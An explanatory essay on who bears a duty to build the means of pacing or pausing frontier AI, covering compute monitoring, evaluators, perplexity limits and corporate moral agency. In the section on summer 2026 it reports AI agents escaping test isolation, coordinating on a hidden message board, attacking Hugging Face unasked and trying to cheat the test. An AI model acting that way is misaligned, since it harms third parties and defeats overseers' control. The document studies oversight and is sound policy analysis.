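# Who has a duty to build the capacity to restrain frontier AI

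## What a duty to build capacity for restraint is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of such companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the pace of this work and whether anyone could slow it. Its 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324.

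The signatories worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building the next AI systems. The leading companies believe they could be close to it, and the signatories see a real risk that capabilities then grow faster than people can understand or control them. Governments, companies and the public might want more time. But competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the signatories write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

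Pacing here means controlling the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified level of capability.

The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They want to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he had talked with the White House about building the tools so that the government would keep the option of using them.

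Some people want the AI companies to start building the capacity for restraint without waiting for Washington. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In September a group of state legislators went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Their request to the companies and the employees' earlier request to the government may both be reasonable. But if the companies and the government each wait for the other, nobody will build the capacity, and it matters whether anyone in particular would then have done wrong.

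### What happened in the summer of 2026

Two events that summer are background to the statement. On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as the first explicit call by a frontier company for a globally coordinated way to pause. Favaro and Clark report that, as of May, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. They extend the trend to recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its successor without people. They do not think AI has reached that point or that it inevitably will.

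Favaro and Clark conclude that the world would be better off if it could slow frontier development or halt it for a time. For a pause to be meaningful, several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Arms-control treaties have solved comparable problems, but the inspections and trust they rely on took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark do not expect to have that long.

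Critics doubted the premise that AI might soon improve itself (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). This doubt is a weaker objection to having the option to pause than to pausing, since people prepare for many things they think unlikely. A week after the paper came out, OpenAI published a post calling for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

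In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using tasks they were supposed to attempt while isolated from the internet. AI agents, meaning models that work through many steps on their own, got round the controls, left one another messages on an improvised board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and much of what they did was an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, a week before the employees'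 statement, and paused some of its training.

The incident is good evidence that a developer can fail for weeks to understand what its own systems are doing. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. The incident is much weaker evidence that international pacing tools would have helped. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention the incident.

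In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, rather than treating it as one company's failure. He points out that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a scientific panel on AI established by the UN General Assembly, which concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

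### Restraint, and being able to restrain

Restraint here means deliberately slowing, pausing, limiting or blocking the development or release of AI systems. The capacity for restraint consists of the technical tools, legal powers, skilled staff and agreements that people need to do this and to check that others have done it. A duty to build that capacity is a duty to make restraint possible beforehand, which is different from a duty to restrain AI if that becomes necessary.

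A capacity-building duty is a duty to create an ability that someone will need to fulfil a later duty. For example, a ferry company must carry lifeboats before any ship is in danger. If a ship starts to sink, the crew has a duty to get the passengers off, but without lifeboats they may be unable to do it. Nobody would sensibly blame the sailors for that. Whoever sent the ship out without lifeboats is at fault, and would be even if the ship had crossed safely, because the duty to carry lifeboats does not depend on an accident happening.

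Someone can believe that governments and companies ought to be able to carry out a slowdown while being undecided about whether they should, or even thinking that a slowdown in 2026 would be a mistake. That is roughly the position of the July signatories, which probably helps explain why so many people from rival companies could sign.

Some restraint needs hardly any new capacity, since a company that wants to stop training its own models can do so. Favaro and Clark accept this, but they think a pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that each company can slow only itself. The missing capacity is therefore mostly the means to restrain several companies and countries at once, and for each of them to see that the rest are complying. The lifeboat comparison fits less well here, because a ferry company can buy its own lifeboats, but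 no single company or state can supply an agreement among all of them.

Even inside one company, the ability to stop a system involves two kinds of control. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do it. The Hugging Face incident fits this distinction. OpenAI had technical means that it was not using, and staff had observations that did not reach the right people. The changes the company announced afterwards included clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

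Capacity is also a separate question because conditional commitments to restraint can depend on it. Anthropic writes that, if verification systems existed, it expects it would slow down or pause, provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The condition is sensible, but it cannot be met until somebody builds the means of verification. Until then, a company could sincerely hold such a commitment for years without ever having to slow down or pause.

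None of this yet shows that anyone has a duty. The July signatories make a request, and Favaro and Clark write about what would be good for the world. Many things would be good to have even though no particular person or body does wrong by not supplying them.

### Who can have a duty, and what blame has to do with it

A moral agent is something that can have duties and deserve blame for failing in them. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) sets out three conditions for holding something responsible. It must be able to judge right and wrong and let those judgements guide its choices. It must have the information it needs to assess those choices, or reasonable access to it. And it must have enough freedom and control for the choices to be its own. An ordinary adult meets all three conditions. A dog pursues goals, but on List's account many animals cannot judge whether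 their aims are permissible, so people do not hold them responsible.

A group agent is an organisation that forms its own judgements and aims through some decision procedure and acts on them. List's examples include companies, courts, universities and states. He contrasts them with pedestrians in a town centre whose movements happen to cause a stampede without any organisation deciding on it. Unorganised groups fall between companies and crowds, because their members could act together but have no shared way of deciding. The world's frontier AI companies, taken together, look much like an unorganised group.

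An organisation may be a group agent without being a moral agent. On some accounts, a company that reliably pursues profit through its board and managers is still incapable of guilt. List thinks suitably organised groups can meet his conditions for moral agency. Others hold that only human beings can, and that calling a company guilty is shorthand for a claim about people in it.

The disagreement is sharpest over blame for the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who caused a harm and deserves blame for it, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who must now make things better. The two often fall on the same party, and some philosophers think that whoever caused a problem must fix it. But Robert Goodin, whose work the entry discusses, observes that whoever caused a harm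 may not be the one now able to remedy it. OpenAI has to answer for what its agents did to Hugging Face, but it does not follow that OpenAI must build a system for American and Chinese companies to check on one another, which it could not build alone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, forward-looking responsibility requires less of a group than blame does. The group must be a purposeful agent that can act in the world and take responsibility for making things happen, but it doesn't need a collective mind. Someone could therefore doubt that a company can ever be guilty and still think it makes sense to assign it a task. This kind of responsibility also lets the party that has it choose how to bring about the required result, which suits a case where nobody is sure yet which tools are best.

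### Moral duties, legal duties and promises

A duty may be moral or legal, and a company may also bind itself by a voluntary promise. These often coincide, but each can exist without the others.

The British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The British government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. Crew members had earlier asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers rejected one such request with a note, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*: "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" A captain has a duty not to sail with the doors open, and he needs a way of knowing whether they are shut to fulfil it. The lights would have given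 him one, which is the sense of "capacity" meant here.

British law made indicator lights compulsory on such ferries from 1 January 1988, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1988). Most people would think the company ought to have fitted them when the crew asked. If they are right, the company had a moral duty to fit the lights before the law specifically required it, whether or not it had promised anything.

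A legal duty can also exist on its own. Nolan notes that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. The law required the suspension regardless of whether it was morally required or whether Anthropic would have done it voluntarily.

Promises work differently, because the party that makes one chooses to take on the obligation. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access like an employee's. This was the first step in a three-step plan for pacing. He made the commitment unilaterally and called on governments to require the same of other companies. A promise normally creates a moral duty to keep it, but that duty begins only when the promise is made and does not bind a rival that promised nothing.

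Those who make promises also tend to be the ones who interpret them. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Nolan reported in late July that several outside experts thought, after the Hugging Face incident, that a model might have reached that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

### Four answers

The ferry disaster left behind a puzzle about who had failed. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, yet, as List recounts, no one ended up legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. A responsibility gap is a harm or failure of this kind, for which no individual seems fully answerable. One could open in advance over frontier AI, if everybody agreed that somebody should build the means of restraint and nobody in particular had failed when it did not appear. There are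 four main positions on who has the duty to build it:

- AI companies, states and standards bodies, which write technical standards for others to follow, have the duty themselves, as organisations.
- Only individual people have it, including the executives, engineers and officials who work in those organisations.
- The duty falls on a group that has yet to organise itself, whose members must first help to form a body able to act.
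- No one has such a duty yet.

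## What has to be built before AI development can be restrained

Whoever has the duty would have to build the means to monitor AI development, evaluate how dangerous it is becoming and stop it. Peter Barnett describes what governments would need in *The Closing Window* (2026). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation whose governance researchers favour an international halt. The paper examines whether governments could still restrain AI later if they came to think the risks unacceptable, and leaves open whether they should do so now.

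Barnett borrows a regime from a draft US–China agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The regime limits compute, the processing power that goes into an AI model, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and chips are easier to locate than ideas. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move every sizeable group of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that weakens the compute limit, and let other countries check all of this. People could keep using existing models.

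The draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. It also bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The regime concentrates on training because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips, and they have no reliable way to check that a developer has deleted every copy.

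Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. That holds if a government needs strong assurance that nobody is cheating. Barnett acknowledges that this infrastructure is less useful to governments that would accept much less assurance and rely on, say, legal liability or companies' own reports. Those governments would have less to build.

### Monitoring chips and their use

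The first step is to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart describe a simple way to do this, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Governments could start immediately if the owners and host countries let the inspectors in. Alternatively, chips could report their own location, and servers around the world could check it by timing their replies, but this would need chips with better protection against tampering.

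Tracking is easier than it sounds because a handful of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett wants governments to keep chips concentrated there, for example by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power over the internet instead. But the number of chips outside large data centres is growing, and states may not want inspectors in military data centres.

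Inspectors then have to tell training from ordinary use. A data centre could keep a register of the work its chips do, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check the register. Both sides would need to trust the computers used for this. Another option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, since large training runs need much more of this traffic than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart think this limit would require only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the chips.

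Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks what the chip is doing. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. That period starts only when someone funds and begins the work. In 2026 Barnett still writes that chip-monitoring mechanisms need to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. These estimates come from a small circle, since Barnett, Scher and Thiergart all wrote from MIRI.

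Monitoring has to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips as algorithms improve. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and efficiency improves tenfold a year. If the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same, it will take 1,000 chips a year from now and 100 a year after that. Monitoring would then have to account for every group of 100 chips, not just very large sites. A group that size would fit in one room and cost about $3 million at 2025 prices.

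If efficiency improves threefold a year, the model will still need about 1,100 chips after two years, but if it improves sixtyfold a year, the model will need three. The draft agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would hold for almost six years at the threefold rate, under three years at the tenfold rate and about 19 months at the sixtyfold rate. A government planning an inspectorate cannot tell from these estimates how long its rules would work. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well as on chips.

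Audited disclosure would show how each company spends its compute. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each company would log all the work on its chips, sort it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their illustrative example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers.

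Once such figures exist, companies could agree to cap the share of compute that goes into capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. Separating safety research from capabilities work looks like the hardest part, because much safety research also makes models more useful and they have no crisp definition to distinguish the two. Still, this tool needs no new hardware. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

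### Evaluating models and the companies that build them

A government can learn from monitoring that a company is training a large model, but not how dangerous the model is. Somebody has to test the model to find that out, and the results have to lead to action. The think tank IFP proposes an if-then rule. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI.

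The tests are not yet good enough to rely on heavily. In November, METR reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025) think a test is the wrong trigger for a pause, because it cannot reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. They would trigger a pause at a compute threshold and use tests to adjust that threshold. If a new model matched the previous best with less compute, an expert panel would lower it.

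Evaluators need expertise and independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that they must understand how tests can go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. They also need to start early enough to catch problems during development. Outside evaluators used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every system it runs. Apollo Research was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports that conclusion.

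Six METR employees are embedded at Anthropic, where they use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can redact confidential information. METR can then disclose that there were redactions and say whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material.

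In the first big test of the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if the aim is to slow frontier development, but the redactions mean that a rival deciding whether to slow down has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence.

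The setup was quick. Anthropic made its commitment in September and announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to get access. OpenAI has since accepted outside assessors too, including Apollo Research, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they have less access than Altman promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Settling what happens when an evaluator finds something alarming is harder. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

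### The dispute over a yardstick

For several companies to stop at the same point, they need a shared measure of progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as that measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A language model first learns by predicting text one small piece at a time, a stage developers call pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better.

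Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is called the loss. They calculate it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were guessing between 2.7 equally likely continuations, and a loss of 0.70 means a perplexity of about 2.

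The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Stanciuc noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Pachocki gives neither a first limit nor a starting date.

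There may not be much time to choose one. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window in five or six months, instead of the roughly three years it would have taken at the old rate. The scores are based on a small set of text, though, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

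Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that using loss as a limit has serious drawbacks.

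The main problem with capping only pretraining is that it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A later model, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Such a cap would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

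The companies' scores are also not comparable. Each company measures loss on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces, which makes their scores look better. This seems fixable, because Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

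They worry more about two other problems. Companies could game the score, so skilled auditors would need to inspect their training methods and data. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held and then advance suddenly if someone lifted or broke it. They support the proposal anyway, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the standard over time.

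Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had already asked for other measurements and admitted that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of later training. The two companies differ more over who should check safety claims. Pachocki wants developers to agree on ways to test one another's claims, while Kaplan also wants evaluators inside each company.

### Being able to stop

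Somebody needs the authority to order a halt. The US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in the summer show that a government can sometimes act quickly against a finished model. Barnett's regime would also need the power to forbid a training run before the model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that officials must be able to revise the rules quickly as the technology changes, citing the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the compute threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

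A company's ability to stop its own work depends mostly on who may give the order and whether staff will follow it. OpenAI has apparently shown that it can stop. Altman and Brockman wrote that it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief notes that they named no outside verifier. A rival deciding whether to pause as well would have had only OpenAI's word that it had paused.

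A crude improvement would be for a country to switch off or disconnect its AI chips and invite inspectors from rival states to check. This requires little new technology, but nobody could use the chips in the meantime. Much of the research on verification looks for ways to avoid that loss of use. Scher and Thiergart note that, for verification in general, more physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. How long it takes to build verification therefore depends partly on how much intrusion governments will accept. Barnett notes that the US and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

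Checking that rivals have stopped their research is harder than checking their chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible tools, including protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and auditors who work full-time inside AI companies. Some of these tools are not ready, but others have good precedents. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

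Scher thinks tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research, which is few enough to monitor. But monitoring them only helps while people do most of the work. Small experiments are also hard to detect, and about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s.

### How governments could lose the option

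Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, in four categories, and rates how reversible each would be.

| Category | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to govern hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Loss of trust in chip monitoring |
| Weaker training limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including running models for longer to get better results | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | |
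| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run autonomously | | |
| Political obstacles | | Public dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing verification; weak enforcement |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, company influence could prove very hard to undo. But the general pattern is plausible, because a better algorithm is harder to reverse than a government's position on inspections.

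Barnett recommends that governments track existing AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways of monitoring chips, track what AI systems can do, and begin diplomacy, above all between the US and China. These measures would give governments the ability to act, but governments would still have to use it in time. The measures themselves would not stop algorithms from improving or companies from training more dangerous models, changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Barnett also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and so recommends building this capacity early, though critics dispute whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

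AI companies could supply several of the tools that are quickest to build. The slower ones depend on governments and chip makers, and the one in the last row below requires rival states to agree.

| Tool | How ready it is | Time needed | Who controls what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and inspecting chips | Usable now | Little, once inspectors have access | Data-centre owners and host governments |
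| Location checks built into chips | Needs more secure chips | Probably a new generation of chips | Chip makers, and governments that could require it |
| Telling training from use | Prototypes | Under two years for one design, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate; years for most | Chip makers, data-centre owners and research funders |
| Audited compute disclosure | A detailed proposal and some voluntary figures | Possibly months | AI companies and their auditors |
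| Tests tied to thresholds | Tests exist but miss a lot | Unknown; needs better science | AI companies, evaluators and whoever sets the thresholds |
| Embedded evaluators | Working, with redactions | About a month at Anthropic | AI companies, unless law requires access |
| Limit based on perplexity | Scores exist, but no agreed limit | Short for a shared test set; unknown for an agreement | AI companies |
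| Legal power to stop training | Partial | As long as legislation takes | Legislatures and governments |
| Internal stopping procedures | In use, but hard to check from outside | Short | Company executives and boards |
| Verification that rivals have stopped | Crude methods usable now | Years for most less intrusive methods | The US and China above all |

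## The view that organisations themselves bear the duty

Companies and governments control nearly everything needed to build the capacity for restraint, so the simplest view is that they have the duty to build it. Most people already talk this way. Someone who thinks the US ought to open talks with China about inspections need not have a particular official in mind, and could still think so after a change of president. Several philosophers argue that such claims can be literally true, because some organisations make their own decisions and can therefore have their own duties.

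### How an organisation can act

Peter French gave an early version of the argument, most fully in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He contrasts a crowd, which becomes a different crowd when its members change, with a company, which stays the same company as its staff come and go. A company also has what French calls an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of positions and their powers, together with rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. If a vice-president signs a contract according to those rules, the company has agreed to it, but it hasn't agreed to a petition she signs at the weekend.

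French concludes that a company can act intentionally and is a moral person in its own right. His account suits a duty that may take years to fulfil. If a company owes the world a reliable way to halt its training runs, it still has that duty after everyone on the board has left.

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) imagine a chemicals manufacturer, Acme, that aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. When Acme's directors consider a new product, they are supposed to ask what follows from the company's existing commitments, which may differ from what they personally prefer. The staff then carry out the plan, even if they dislike it or have never thought about it. Acme will probably weaken its environmental goal if the environmentally responsible version proves extremely expensive, and give the goal more weight if that version sells well.

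A person's beliefs, desires and intentions produce this sort of adjustment. Björnsson and Hess conclude that Acme has states that play the same role, and that these states belong to Acme and not to any of its employees. Hess had already used a similar account in *The free will of corporations* (2014) to answer the worry that a company is a puppet moved by outside forces.

List gives a shorter argument in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals and beliefs, and some scholars of international relations do the same with states. List thinks that if the best explanations need an assumption, people have a provisional reason to accept it as true, as they do with gravity. An organisation can therefore count as an agent even if its members disagree fiercely, as long as treating it as one still explains what it does.

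This standard is easy to meet, since List allows that even a thermostat can count as a very simple agent, and a thermostat has no duties. Defenders of the view also need to show that an organisation can form judgements, including moral ones, that are more than a summary of what its members think.

### A board that disagrees with its members

Suppose an AI company has a policy of pausing a training run if and only if (P) the model has crossed a danger threshold and (Q) the safeguards are inadequate. Three directors have to apply it. Director A accepts both P and Q. B accepts P but thinks the safeguards are adequate. C accepts Q but thinks the model is still below the threshold.

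| | P: threshold crossed? | Q: safeguards inadequate? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's views contradict one another, even though each director's views are consistent. By majority vote, the board holds that the threshold has been crossed, that the safeguards are inadequate, that it must pause whenever both are true, and that it should not pause. If regulators asked the company to explain its position, it could not give a coherent answer.

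Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed about courts with several judges. Philip Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, uses the same pattern of votes and describes a simple repair that he and List proposed in *Group Agency* (2011). After every vote, the members check whether the result fits what they have already decided. If it doesn't, they look for a compromise.

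The board has to give up P, give up Q, or accept that it must pause. Whichever it chooses, it will adopt a view that two of its three directors reject. If it pauses, B and C will have to carry out a pause they voted against. If it gives up Q instead, the company's official view will be that its safeguards are adequate, though A and C think they are not.

The directors could also vote only on P and Q and then draw the conclusion that follows, which List calls the premise-based procedure. The group's decision can then differ even more from its members' views. If the policy has a third condition, (R) that pausing would reduce the danger, each of the three directors might reject a different condition and accept the other two. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the board must pause, though no director thinks it should. List's example is a court that finds a defendant liable when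 all three judges think he isn't.

A cleverer voting rule will not remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a rule will sometimes produce a contradiction or leave a question unanswered if it accepts any combination of consistent views, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Requiring unanimity, for example, would prevent contradictions but leave this board with no view about the threshold, the safeguards or the pause. The result does not apply to the premise-based procedure, because that procedure does not settle the pause by counting votes on the pause.

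Pettit uses this dilemma against Thomas Hobbes, who thought that an organisation has no mind of its own. On Pettit's reading, Hobbes held that it borrows one from either a single ruler or mechanical majority voting. The dilemma shows that an organisation cannot safely rely on majority voting for this, because the results can conflict. Its members have to notice the conflicts and decide together what the organisation will think, and Pettit infers that they thereby make up a mind that belongs to the organisation.

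The inference is partly sound. The board does not reach its view on pausing by counting its directors' views on pausing, so polling them on that question would not reveal the company's position. But the board's view still depends entirely on how the directors voted on other questions and which procedure they adopted, and calling the result a "mind" may be an overstatement.

Pettit also accepts that an organisation under one person's absolute control merely expresses that person's mind. The philosopher Stephanie Collins is more permissive. In *Precis of Group Duties*, she thinks that a group can have duties even if its procedure is dictatorial, provided the procedure can take moral considerations into account. How much this matters for companies with dominant founders depends on how those companies work in practice.

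### Pettit's three conditions

List's conditions for holding something responsible are based on three that Pettit set out in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). Pettit later compared his three to the traditional Catholic conditions for serious sin.

First, the agent must face a choice that matters morally. A food company meets this condition when it finds that a product may be toxic and has to decide whether to withdraw it.

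The agent must also be able to judge the options, which means understanding what people normally expect and having access to the evidence. A carmaker can do this if its engineers report a possible brake fault to a committee that weighs the danger to drivers and records a conclusion.

Finally, the agent must be able to act on its judgement. An AI developer meets this condition if a safety committee reports its finding to someone with the authority to halt a training run, and that person halts it for the reason the committee gave.

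Pettit thinks companies meet these conditions partly because they can speak for themselves. A company authorises certain people to state its views and make commitments, and its members are then expected to live up to them. If its officers agree to repay a loan, unhappy shareholders cannot void the agreement by arguing that the officers misread the company's intentions, because the officers were authorised to decide what those intentions were.

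Pettit's account also explains why the wording of AI companies' commitments matters. An agent that only predicts what it will do can later excuse itself by saying that it changed its mind or that it was mistaken about itself. An agent that declares an intention can only say that it changed its mind, and one that promises can use neither excuse. Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow down under certain conditions therefore leaves it with more excuses than a promise would.

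Pettit argues that even when a company has promised nothing, people can hold it to standards that everyone knows apply, such as not deceiving others, if it has not rejected them. These standards rule out hiding a fault in a car, but it is less clear that they require companies to build the means to restrain AI, because that expectation is recent and many people do not share it.

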